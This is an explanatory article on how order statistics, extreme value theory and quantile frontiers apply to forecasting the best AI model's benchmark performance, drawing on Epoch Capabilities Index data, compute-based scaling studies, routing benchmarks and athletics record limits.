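# Order statistics and the forecasting of frontier AI performance

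## What is an order statistic, and how does it describe the best AI model?

An order statistic is the value that holds a given rank in a sample, such as the third largest or the largest, which is called the sample maximum. Many statements about the state of artificial intelligence use a sample maximum. For example, when someone says that the best AI model now scores 90% on a test, 90% is the maximum of all the known scores on that test. The maximum depends on how good AI models are in general, how many there are, and how much they differ. Anyone who extrapolates from past best scores is therefore forecasting an order statistic, which can behave quite differently from an average.

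No single paper seems to set out the statistics of the best AI model in full. The relevant ideas come from the theory of order statistics, the related theory of records, extreme value theory (the mathematics of the largest values in large samples) and recent studies that forecast AI performance.

### Scores, samples and distributions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI models, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. A developer releases a model by making a particular version available, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Each released model that someone tests adds a score, and the scores under study form a sample of size n.

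Statisticians assume the sample comes from a distribution, a rule that gives the probability of each range of scores. They often write it as a cumulative distribution function, F(x), the probability that a single score is x or lower. If F(70) = 0.9, then nine models in ten score 70 or less, and 70 is the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile. The mean is the centre of the distribution, and the standard deviation, here called the spread, measures how far scores typically lie from it.

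The simplest theory assumes that scores are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Independent means that knowing one score gives no information about the next. Identically distributed means that every score comes from the same distribution, F. Repeated throws of one die meet both conditions. Scores from AI models meet neither very well, since newer models tend to be better than older ones and many share a developer, a design or training data. The i.i.d. case is still the place to start because it isolates the effect of the number of models on the best score.

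### The distribution of the maximum

Put the n scores in increasing order and call them X(1), X(2) and so on up to X(n). X(1) is the lowest score and X(n) is the maximum. Tsun, in *Order Statistics*, a chapter of a University of Washington course text, derives the distribution of the maximum in three steps. The maximum is at or below some level x if, and only if, every score is:

P(X(n) ≤ x) = P(X1 ≤ x and X2 ≤ x and … and Xn ≤ x)

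Because the scores are independent, the probability that all of these things happen is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(X(n) ≤ x) = P(X1 ≤ x) × P(X2 ≤ x) × … × P(Xn ≤ x)

And because the scores share one distribution, each factor is F(x), so that

P(X(n) ≤ x) = F(x)^n

The derivation works for any shape of F. The formula for the i-th lowest score needs one more idea. For that score to land at x, i − 1 scores must fall below x, one must fall at x, and the other n − i must fall above it. Counting the ways to arrange this gives the density (the relative likelihood of each value):

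n! / ((i − 1)! (n − i)!) × F(x)^(i−1) × (1 − F(x))^(n−i) × f(x)

where f is the density of a single score. With i = n this shrinks to n F(x)^(n−1) f(x), the density of the maximum. The University of Colorado's *Order Statistics*, a set of course notes, reaches the same formulas and explains why they assume a continuous scale: if scores can tie, "the 12th largest value" may not exist. Scores on a short benchmark do tie, so there the formulas are approximations.

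Tsun also shows that when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the i-th lowest of n draws has an average value of i/(n + 1). Four draws therefore divide the interval, on average, into five equal parts. The same formula applies to any continuous distribution once scores are converted to percentiles. The best of 9 models is on average at the 90th percentile of the distribution it came from, and the best of 99 is at the 99th.

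To turn percentiles back into points, one needs the shape of the distribution. The usual first choice is the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, the expected maximum is the average of all possible values of x, weighted by the density just given:

E[X(n)] = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here Φ and φ are the F and f of the standard normal distribution, and the integral runs over all values of x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, evaluates it numerically. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, tabulates the expected maximum for n up to 200. It is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. For any other normal distribution, the expected maximum is the mean plus that number times the standard deviation.

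Suppose that models score 60 on average with a spread of 8. The expected best of 10 is 60 + 8 × 1.54, or 72.3, and the expected best of 100 is 80.1. Someone who saw only the top score would see a gain of nearly 8 points, even though the typical model still scored 60 and no developer had improved anything.

| Number of models | Expected best, in spreads above the mean | Expected best score | Standard deviation of the best score |
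|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 78.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 80.1 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 82.0 | 3.2 |

The last column uses the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) for the standard deviation of the largest normal draw. The best score is itself random, so two sets of ten models from the same distribution could easily have best scores 5 points apart.

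F(x)^n also gives the chance that none of n models scores above a particular threshold x. In this example, a single model has a 93.3% chance of scoring 72 or less. For 10 models, the chance that all of them do so is 0.933^10, or about 50%. For 100 models it is about 0.1%, so at least one is almost certain to score above 72.

The gains also shrink as models are added. Going from 10 models to 100 adds 7.8 points, while going from 100 to 200 adds 1.9. The best score climbs this slowly when scores follow a normal distribution, and it would climb faster if the distribution had a fatter upper tail.

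### One scale for many benchmarks

This arithmetic works poorly for percentage scores near 100%. If the mean were 85% and the standard deviation still 8 points, the expected best score among 100 models would be 105%, which is impossible. On real benchmarks, strong models cluster just below 100% and weak models cluster near the bottom, so scores at either end don't show which model is better. A benchmark that is informative today may be useless within a year or two, which is too little time to establish a trend.

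Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale to get round this. Their method is the origin of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains and which supplies most of the real data in the sections that follow. The idea resembles the Elo ratings of chess, where a puzzle can have a rating as well as a player. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

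score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, close to 100% when capability is much higher, and close to 0% when it is much lower.

The slope sets how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well but goes out of date sooner.

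Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 known scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. A computer searched for the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The method uses no release dates or information about computing power, so any rise over time in the estimated capabilities comes from the scores.

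The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and only differences carry meaning. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no upper limit, so it is better suited to describing a maximum than a percentage is.

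Epoch AI has since replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a distribution of plausible values for each model. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, reported with a 90% interval.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page, the ECI draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included, and Epoch leaves out models from before 2023. When a model has run a benchmark under several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch keeps the highest score, so the model's ECI already includes the maximum of a small sample before anyone compares models.

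The scale's weak point is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its own field. But on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores, which is enough to rank models broadly but not to separate models of similar ability.

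### Maximum, k-th best, quantile and record

Epoch AI published a table of the index using data from 1 September 2026. It covers about 230 models released between February 2023 and August 2026, listing each model's developer, release date, ECI score and 90% interval, and it includes a fitted trend line. Scores range from 54.33 for stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small early model, to 162.48 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

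Twelve of the models came out in July 2026. In this sample, the maximum, X(12), is 161.59, the score of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is second at 161.06, and GPT-5.6 Terra is third at 158.86. The sample median is 154.3. The k-th best score is also an order statistic, but it takes k high scores to push it up, so a single outlier moves it less than it moves the maximum. In the normal example above, the second best of ten has an expected score of 68.0, compared with 72.3 for the best.

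A quantile of the underlying distribution does not depend on the number of models. With a mean of 60 and a spread of 8, the 98th percentile is 76.4 whether developers release ten models or a thousand. The expected best score, however, rises with the number of models, from below 76.4 with 10 models to above it with 100.

A record is a score higher than every score released before it, so it depends on the order of arrival. Claude Opus 5 was the best model released in July 2026, but it didn't set a record because Claude Fable 5 had scored higher in June. It would have set one if Anthropic had released it at the start of April. Between records, the best score to date stays flat. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

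Epoch's table labels 23 models as state of the art on release, but it keeps separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all others. Five of the 23 scored below a reasoning model that was already out. The other 18 beat every earlier model in the table.

The record-holder can change even without a new release, because Epoch refits all scores together as data arrive. In the data behind Epoch's study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 is ahead by 162.48 to 161.71.

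### Why forecasters watch the best model

One reason is that a capability exists as soon as one model has it. If one model can find security flaws in software, for instance, the software is not much safer just because a hundred other models can't. People who want the strongest model can also usually switch to it.

The average also moves for reasons that have little to do with progress. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released six Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes, with ECI scores that range from 87.28 to 119.20 and average 107.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, released six days earlier, scored 136.64. The six Alibaba models lowered the average for that month's releases but did not change the best score.

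Tracking top models may also give early warning if AI progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues simulated capabilities suddenly starting to grow twice as fast, and a test that focused on frontier models detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. The test also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, so they recommend it as a prompt for closer study.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) argues against fitting a line through the maximum scores. It estimates the score that developers can expect from a given amount of training computation, and for that purpose, it argues, "one rarely cares about the single best model" that anyone has managed to train. A line through the maxima mixes real improvement with chance differences in how many models developers trained and how hard they searched for good settings.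 It also gives full weight to outliers, such as a model whose training data contained the test questions. The paper instead fits a high quantile, around the 98th percentile.

The objection is valid for a developer planning a budget, who needs to know what a competent team can achieve. It is weaker for someone asking whether any model can yet do a particular task, because that question is by definition about the maximum.

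## Which results should count as the frontier?

Forecasters have no agreed definition of the frontier. The maximum score shows whether any model can do a task, but it may mislead someone comparing two periods or counting the companies that have reached a given level.

The choice also changes the numbers. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 contains 41 models released between January and June of that year, with ECI scores from 142.4 to 162.5. Here are several definitions applied to those 41 scores:

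| Definition of the frontier | ECI score | Rise if the top score were 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 162.5 | 10.0 |
| Third best | 158.7 | 0 |
| Mean of the top five | 159.8 | 2.0 |
| 98th percentile | 162.5 | 10.0 |
| 90th percentile | 157.7 | 0 |
| Expected best of 10 random draws | 159.1 | 2.2 |

The individual scores are Epoch's, and the other figures are calculated from them. As a rough test of stability, the last column assumes that Epoch overestimated the top model, Claude Fable 5, by 10 points.

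The best and third-best scores are 3.8 points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about three months of progress. The best score first passed 158 on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The third-best score to date passed 158 on 23 April, and the fifth-best on 9 July. Two forecasters using the same data could therefore differ by four months on when AI reached that level.

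### The best score to date

The best score to date, or running maximum, rises only when a model sets a record. In the first half of 2026, four records raised it from 155.1 to 156.2, 158.6, 161.7 and finally 162.5. The other 37 models released in that period had no effect on it.

Epoch uses a related rule for its trend line, which is a straight line through the scores of only those models that were the best of their kind on release. The line keeps rising between records, while the running maximum stays flat. On 13 August 2026, the line stood at 164.5, but the best score to date was 162.5. The line is therefore a better guide to the next record than to the best model available on a particular day.

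The running maximum is easy to calculate, but it depends on one score at a time, and that score may be partly due to luck. Epoch's 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for the runner-up, GPT-5.5 Pro. These intervals overlap so much that it is unclear which model is better. If the top score is an overestimate, it remains the maximum until another model scores higher or someone corrects it.

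### The third best, the top five and the top ten

The third-best score doesn't depend on the size of the winner's lead. Among the 41 models it is GPT-5.5's 158.67, and it would be the same if Claude Fable 5 had scored 172. But if a mistake lifted a middling model to the top of the table, GPT-5.5 Pro would drop to third place and the third-best score would rise to 161.7.

Averaging the top five results uses more of the data than taking the maximum, but it is not always steadier. Removing Claude Fable 5 would lower the maximum by 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro is close behind, but it would lower the mean of the top five by 1.2 points, because GPT-5.4, at 156.5, would enter the top five.

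Both measures give some idea of how many developers have matched the best model. But the top five models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day. If we count only each company's best model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro is third, at 154.6. That figure is more useful for judging how many companies can supply a model of a given standard.

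A fixed rank also corresponds to different percentiles in samples of different sizes. For i.i.d. scores, the third best of 41 is on average at the 93rd percentile of the underlying distribution, while the third best of 12 is at the 77th. The third-best model from a month with few releases is therefore not comparable with the third-best from a half-year with many.

Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models, defines "frontier model" differently, as any model that was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An earlier description, in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, included only the top five. The *AI Models* changelog records a clarification of the rule in May 2025 but doesn't give the old and new versions, so anyone comparing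 older and newer studies should check which rule each one used.

This definition ranks models by training compute. That is convenient for studying whether more compute leads to better scores, since the scores play no part in choosing the models. It can mislead as a guide to ability, because it includes a high-compute model that performs poorly and leaves out a low-compute model that outperforms all the others. The ranking is also uncertain because it relies on estimates of compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A model with a "likely" estimate of 10^25 FLOP may have used anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and an error of that size could easily move it into or out of the top 10.

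### A high quantile at each level of compute

A frontier can also be plotted against compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated how high scores reach among models with a given amount of pre-training compute. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Developers then refine this base model using various methods, together called post-training. One base model can have hundreds of post-trained versions with very different scores.

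The data cover about 7,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models. About 5,000 had public scores, mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks publicly downloadable models. The researchers tested the rest. They used six benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, BBH and MUSR for reasoning, MATH Level 5 for difficult competition mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science and MMLU-Pro for broad knowledge.

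For each benchmark they fitted a curve to the 0.98 quantile of scores at each level of compute. If z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the curve is

q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + βz)

where σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. The curve starts near y₀ at low compute and levels off at y₀ + L. The slope β cannot be negative, so extra compute never lowers the curve.

Ordinary curve fitting would produce a line through the middle of the data. To reach the upper edge, Zhang and colleagues used a measure of error called the pinball loss. Let r be a model's score minus the height of the curve. The loss is

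0.98 × r if the model is above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it is below

A point above the curve adds 49 times as much loss as a point the same distance below. Moving the curve up slightly increases the loss by 0.02 per unit of movement for each model below it and reduces the loss by 0.98 for each model above it. The two effects balance when 98% of the models are below the curve and 2% are above. The researchers used a slightly smoothed version of this loss, which is easier to minimise.

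They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models held for newer ones. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first running through June 2024 and the others covering the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a curve in each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods shared. On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from its target by 2.2 percentage points. The difference was 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 points for a more flexible curve.

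On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the error stayed within 2 points from one period to the next. That standard is looser than it sounds, because only 2% of new models are supposed to beat the curve. A curve drawn above every model would have an error of exactly 2 points, and so would a curve that 4% of new models beat. Still, the result suggests that the best attainable scores on these four benchmarks depended mainly on compute and changed little over those months.

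Mathematics was different, because too many new models beat the old curve on MATH Level 5, especially in the earliest comparison. IFEval showed the same pattern more weakly. When the researchers tested models released up to March 2026, the old curves were still above nearly all the best scores except on MATH Level 5, where the frontier had risen mainly among models with the most compute.

A separate analysis held model size fixed instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the estimated frontier on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest, and on MMLU-Pro from 15% to 52%. So even a benchmark with a stable compute curve can show large gains at a fixed model size over a longer period. The findings do not necessarily conflict, since training a small model on more text also uses more compute.

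Zhang and colleagues avoided the raw maxima because these depend on how many models each group contains. In early 2025 the data included 197 models built on Llama-3-8B and 48 built on Phi-4. If both groups had the same normal distribution of scores, the best model in the larger group would still score, on average, about half a standard deviation higher than the best in the smaller group.

Outliers were another concern. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they noted that several independent models usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions.

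Unlike a line through past maxima, a quantile curve has a built-in check against later data, because about 2% of new models should score above it. Estimating a quantile also requires less testing. The researchers recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget by choosing which models to test. That method can't identify the maximum with certainty, because any untested model might be the best.

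The method needs plenty of data, however. With fewer than 50 models, the sample's 98th percentile is its highest score, so the two are identical in the table of 41 models. The method also needs to know how much compute each model used, which the companies with the strongest models often don't publish. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of public data on leading commercial models, scores on GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest did not.

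### The expected best of m draws

Economists faced a similar problem when comparing firms. A production frontier is the greatest output a firm can obtain from a given amount of input. The simplest estimate is the highest output among all firms that used no more than that amount. If the input is calendar time and the output is a benchmark score, this estimate is the running maximum. It has the same weakness, since one firm's badly recorded data can distort the whole frontier.

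Cazals, Florens and Simar (2002), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed a less extreme benchmark: the expected best of m firms drawn at random, where the analyst chooses m. For scores that cannot be negative, it is

ψ(m) = ∫ (1 − F(u)^m) du

with the integral running from zero upwards. Here 1 − F(u)^m is the probability that the best of the m draws is above u. Adding up that probability over every level u gives the average value of the best draw. With m = 1 the result is the ordinary mean, and as m grows it approaches the full frontier.

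With real data, the observed share of scores at or below u replaces F(u). The estimate then becomes a weighted average of all n scores, in which the i-th lowest has a weight of

(i/n)^m − ((i − 1)/n)^m

For the 41 models and m = 10, the top score has a weight of 22%, the second 17% and the third 14%. The top five together have 73%. The weighted average is 159.1. With m = 41 it rises only to 161.8, because the models are drawn with replacement and there is a 36% chance that all 41 draws miss the top model.

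Cazals and colleagues tried their method on about 10,000 French post offices, using labour as the input and the volume of delivered mail as the output. They wanted the lowest cost, so they calculated the expected minimum of 30 draws instead of the maximum. About 27% of the offices had costs below this benchmark, but only about 10% did when the benchmark used 50 draws. A manager could read the 30-draw benchmark as the lowest cost to expect among 30 offices that handle at least as much mail.

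For AI, the main advantage is that m can stay the same when the number of releases changes. The July 2026 models were stronger as a group than those of the previous six months, although their best score was slightly lower, at 161.6 compared with 162.5. The earlier period had 41 models and July had only 12, so the earlier period had more chances to produce a high score. With 10 draws from each group, the expected best rises from 159.1 for January to June to 160.9 for July.

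Daouia and Gijbels showed in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* that expected maxima and quantiles are closely related. The best of m draws has an even chance of being at or below x when F(x)^m = 1/2, or F(x) = (1/2)^(1/m). The quantile at that level is therefore the median of the best of m draws, while Cazals and colleagues proposed using its mean as their measure. For m = 10, this is the 0.933 quantile, which among the 41 models is the third-best score, 158.7. The 0.98 quantile corresponds to m of about 34, so the curves for compute roughly trace the median score of the best of 34 models.

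Bad data affect the two measures differently. The expected best of m draws always gives the top score some weight, so a single outlier can raise the result without limit. Outliers don't distort a quantile until they make up more than a certain share of the sample. But once the quantile falls on an outlier, it includes the whole error, whereas the expected best also gives weight to other scores. Daouia and Gijbels recommend calculating both and checking whether they lead to similar conclusions. The choice of m is a matter of judgement, and a forecast that uses the expected best should state the value chosen.

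### The best answer to each question

All the frontiers so far use one overall score per model. Another approach is to pick the best model for each question. Suppose model A solves 70 questions out of 100, and model B solves 60, including 20 that A gets wrong. The best single score is 70%, but someone who always knew which model to use would get 90%.

To put this more generally, let p be the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. The two frontiers take the same steps in a different order:

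best single model = the maximum, over models, of the average p over questions

per-question frontier = the average, over questions, of the maximum p over models

The per-question frontier can never be lower than the best single model's score, because on every question the most suitable model is at least as likely to answer correctly as any other. The two are equal only if one model is at least as good as all the others on every question. ECI scores can't show the difference, since they reduce each model to one number.

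Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *The Capability Frontier*, using 21 models and 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, following instructions and tasks that require a series of actions. Each model attempted each question 10 times. The top model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. A hypothetical oracle that knew every model's true chance of success and chose the best model for each question would have scored 88.8%. The gain was largest on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, from 70.5% to 86.4%. An oracle could also have matched the top model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

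The researchers describe the improvement in accuracy as a 54% reduction in errors. That figure is the average of the percentage reductions on the 16 benchmarks, so it gives a lot of weight to tests that were already nearly solved. On the C++ version of HumanEval-X, a coding test, a rise in accuracy from 95.1% to 99.3% counts as an 86% reduction. The average error rate across the benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

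The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", comes from a more generous calculation, in which all 21 models answer every question 10 times and a free, perfect judge picks a correct answer if there is one. The average score is then 95.2%, but the average cost rises from 17 cents to $9.34. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that no real judge is free or perfect.

Such a judge also gives full credit for lucky guesses. With only one attempt per model, the calculation gives a score of 100% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. But if 21 models guessed at random and independently, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one answered a given question correctly.

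Even the oracle that chooses a model in advance is hard to measure, because nobody knows each model's true chance of success. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and try it 10 times, the highest success rate among them will average about 79% by chance alone. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by extrapolating to a very large number of attempts and by fitting a statistical model based on each question's difficulty and topic and each AI model's aptitude. The correction lowered the average accuracy only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench it lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. Ten attempts are few for this purpose, since the researchers' simulations suggested that the simple extrapolation formula needs about 50.

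Epoch AI has applied a similar idea to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the share of problems GPT-5 solved at least once over 32 runs appeared to level off below 50%. Together, all the models and runs available to Epoch solved 57%. No single model could do that at the time, but later models have scored well above it.

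The per-question frontier would describe a usable system if software could predict which model to use for each question. Programs that attempt this are called routers. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested 10 routing methods with 33 models and 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever any model gave one. The best router closed only about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle.

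Choosing the best model for each dataset would not help much either, since an oracle that did so scored 73.1%. Most of the gap comes from differences between individual questions, which are hard to predict. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods and found that they could identify models' broad strengths but had trouble predicting which model would succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 percentage points. A router has to choose a model without access to any model's answer, and the wording of a question may not indicate which model will get it right.

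## How does the best score depend on the number of models and the spread between them?

If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is the mean plus the spread times c(n), where c(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With 40 models, c(n) is 2.16, so a one-point rise in the spread adds 2.16 points to the expected best score, while a one-point rise in the mean adds one point. Adding models raises the expected best score only by increasing c(n), which grows very slowly with n.

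### Doubling the number of models

A rough argument shows how slowly. The best of n models should lie near the level that about one model in n exceeds. Far above the mean, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than x spreads above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives

x = √(2 ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This expression rises only from 3.0 for a hundred models to 5.3 for a million.

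The approximation √(2 ln n) describes the rate of growth better than the level. For 40 models it gives 2.72, while the correct value is 2.16, because the rough argument leaves out a factor that makes the tail thinner. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) gives the usual correction, which subtracts ln(√(4π ln n)) / √(2 ln n). Adding 0.577 / √(2 ln n), which accounts for the mean of the maximum's limiting distribution, brings the estimate for 40 models to 2.22. The remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n, and no other choice of constants improves on that rate. Going from 100 models to 10,000 only halves 1/ln n, so with a few dozen models it is better to calculate c(n) numerically.

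Each doubling of the number of models also adds less to the expected best score than the one before. Going from 10 models to 20 adds 0.33 times the spread, from 40 to 80 adds 0.27 times, and from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.19 times.

The 41 models released in the first half of 2026 had a spread of 5.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that spread, going from 40 models to 80 would raise the expected best score by 1.4 points. Raising the mean by 1.4 points or increasing the spread by 12% would have the same effect. At the reasoning models' pace of about 14 points a year, doubling the number of models equals about five weeks of progress. To gain 14 points only by releasing more models, developers would need to release more than 700,000 instead of 40.

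These figures assume that the additional models come from the same distribution as the rest. Adding forty small models that run on phones would raise the best score very little.

### Three types of upper tail

The slow growth also depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its upper tail. The main result here is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution, subtract one number and divide by another, choosing both to suit n. If the result settles into a stable distribution as n grows, and does not collapse to a single value, that distribution must belong to one of three families:

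- The Gumbel family covers tails that thin out quickly, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions. The maximum usually keeps rising, but slowly.
- The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, in which extreme values are much more common. Each doubling of n eventually multiplies the maximum by a fixed factor.
- The Weibull family covers tails that end at a finite limit in a particular way. Each doubling of n eventually shrinks the gap between the maximum and the limit by a fixed proportion.

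A single formula covers all three. The probability that the rescaled maximum is at or below x is

exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

where γ is the extreme value index. It is zero for the Gumbel family, where the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), positive for the Fréchet family and negative for the Weibull family. The theorem does not guarantee that the maximum settles down at all. Scores that can take only a few whole-number values, for example, may not meet its conditions.

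The following calculations show how much the shape of the distribution can matter. Each distribution has the same mean (150.6) and spread (5.3) as the models from the first half of 2026.

| Distribution of scores | Family | Expected best of 41 | Gain from doubling to 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Weibull | 159.4 | 0.2 |
| Normal | Gumbel | 162.2 | 1.4 |
| Exponential | Gumbel | 168.2 | 3.7 |
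| Power law with γ = 1/3 | Fréchet | 170.2 | 7.4 |

The actual best score was 162.5, close to the figure for a normal distribution. But a single maximum is weak evidence about the tail. If the scores were exponential, the best of 41 would have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 162.5 would not be surprising. The normal and exponential distributions belong to the same family but give very different gains from doubling the number of models, so knowing the family is not enough to predict the best score among a few dozen models.

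### Why percentages need a different scale

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, however capable the models become, so they bunch together near that limit. A model that improves from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of its errors, while one that improves from 90% to 95% removes half. Counting both as five-point gains makes progress seem to slow down as models approach 100%.

One remedy is to convert each score p to log-odds:

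log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Because the log-odds scale has no upper end, a normal distribution on it can't produce a score above 100%. In the earlier example of 100 models with a mean of 85% and a spread of 8 percentage points, the normal formula gave an expected best of 105%. A score of 85% has log-odds of 1.73, and near that score 8 points correspond to about 0.63 in log-odds. The expected best is then 1.73 + 2.51 × 0.63, or 3.31, which converts back to about 96.5%.

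Log-odds also have a direct link to the ECI. Its formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), can be rearranged as

log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

On any one benchmark, the log-odds rise linearly with the model's latent (unobserved) capability, C. With the slopes given earlier, a model 10 ECI points stronger should have log-odds 0.8 higher on WeirdML and 2.1 higher on ARC-AGI.

Both scales leave some problems unsolved. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, and if some of the official answers are wrong, even an excellent model may never reach 100%. Using a scale with no built-in ceiling also doesn't settle whether ability itself has a limit, a question statisticians have studied most thoroughly in sport.

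### Estimating a limit from sports results

*Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006; journal version 2008) estimates the best possible result in each of 28 athletics events. Einmahl and Magnus ranked the personal bests of many top athletes and examined how the results bunch together near the top, rather than extending a line through past world records. If the gaps between successive results shrink quickly enough, the distribution has an endpoint a finite distance beyond the record.

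Gruisen (2017), in *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, set out the calculation and repeated it with newer data. Choose a high threshold, such as the result ranked just below the top k. Use the results above it to estimate the extreme value index γ and a scale a, which measures how widely those results are spread. When γ is negative, the estimated limit is

limit = threshold + a / |γ|

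Such estimates are fragile because, in this formula, a small error in γ can move the limit a long way. If a is 1, the limit lies 5 units above the threshold when γ is −0.2, but 20 units above it when γ is −0.05. If γ is zero or more, the formula gives no limit.

The 100 metres is an example of the method at its best. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) used 25,244 results from 5,618 men to estimate γ at about −0.20. With that value, speed should fall linearly with the fifth root of an athlete's rank. The fifth roots of 1, 32, 243 and 1,024 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the speeds at those ranks should be about equally spaced. Adding one more step of the same size to the fastest speed gives the estimated limit, which corresponds to rank zero.

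The estimated limit for men was 9.56 seconds, only 0.02 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's world record, with 95% confidence that the true limit was no lower than 9.49 seconds. For women, the estimated limit was 10.34 seconds, compared with a record of 10.49, and the 95% lower bound was 10.20.

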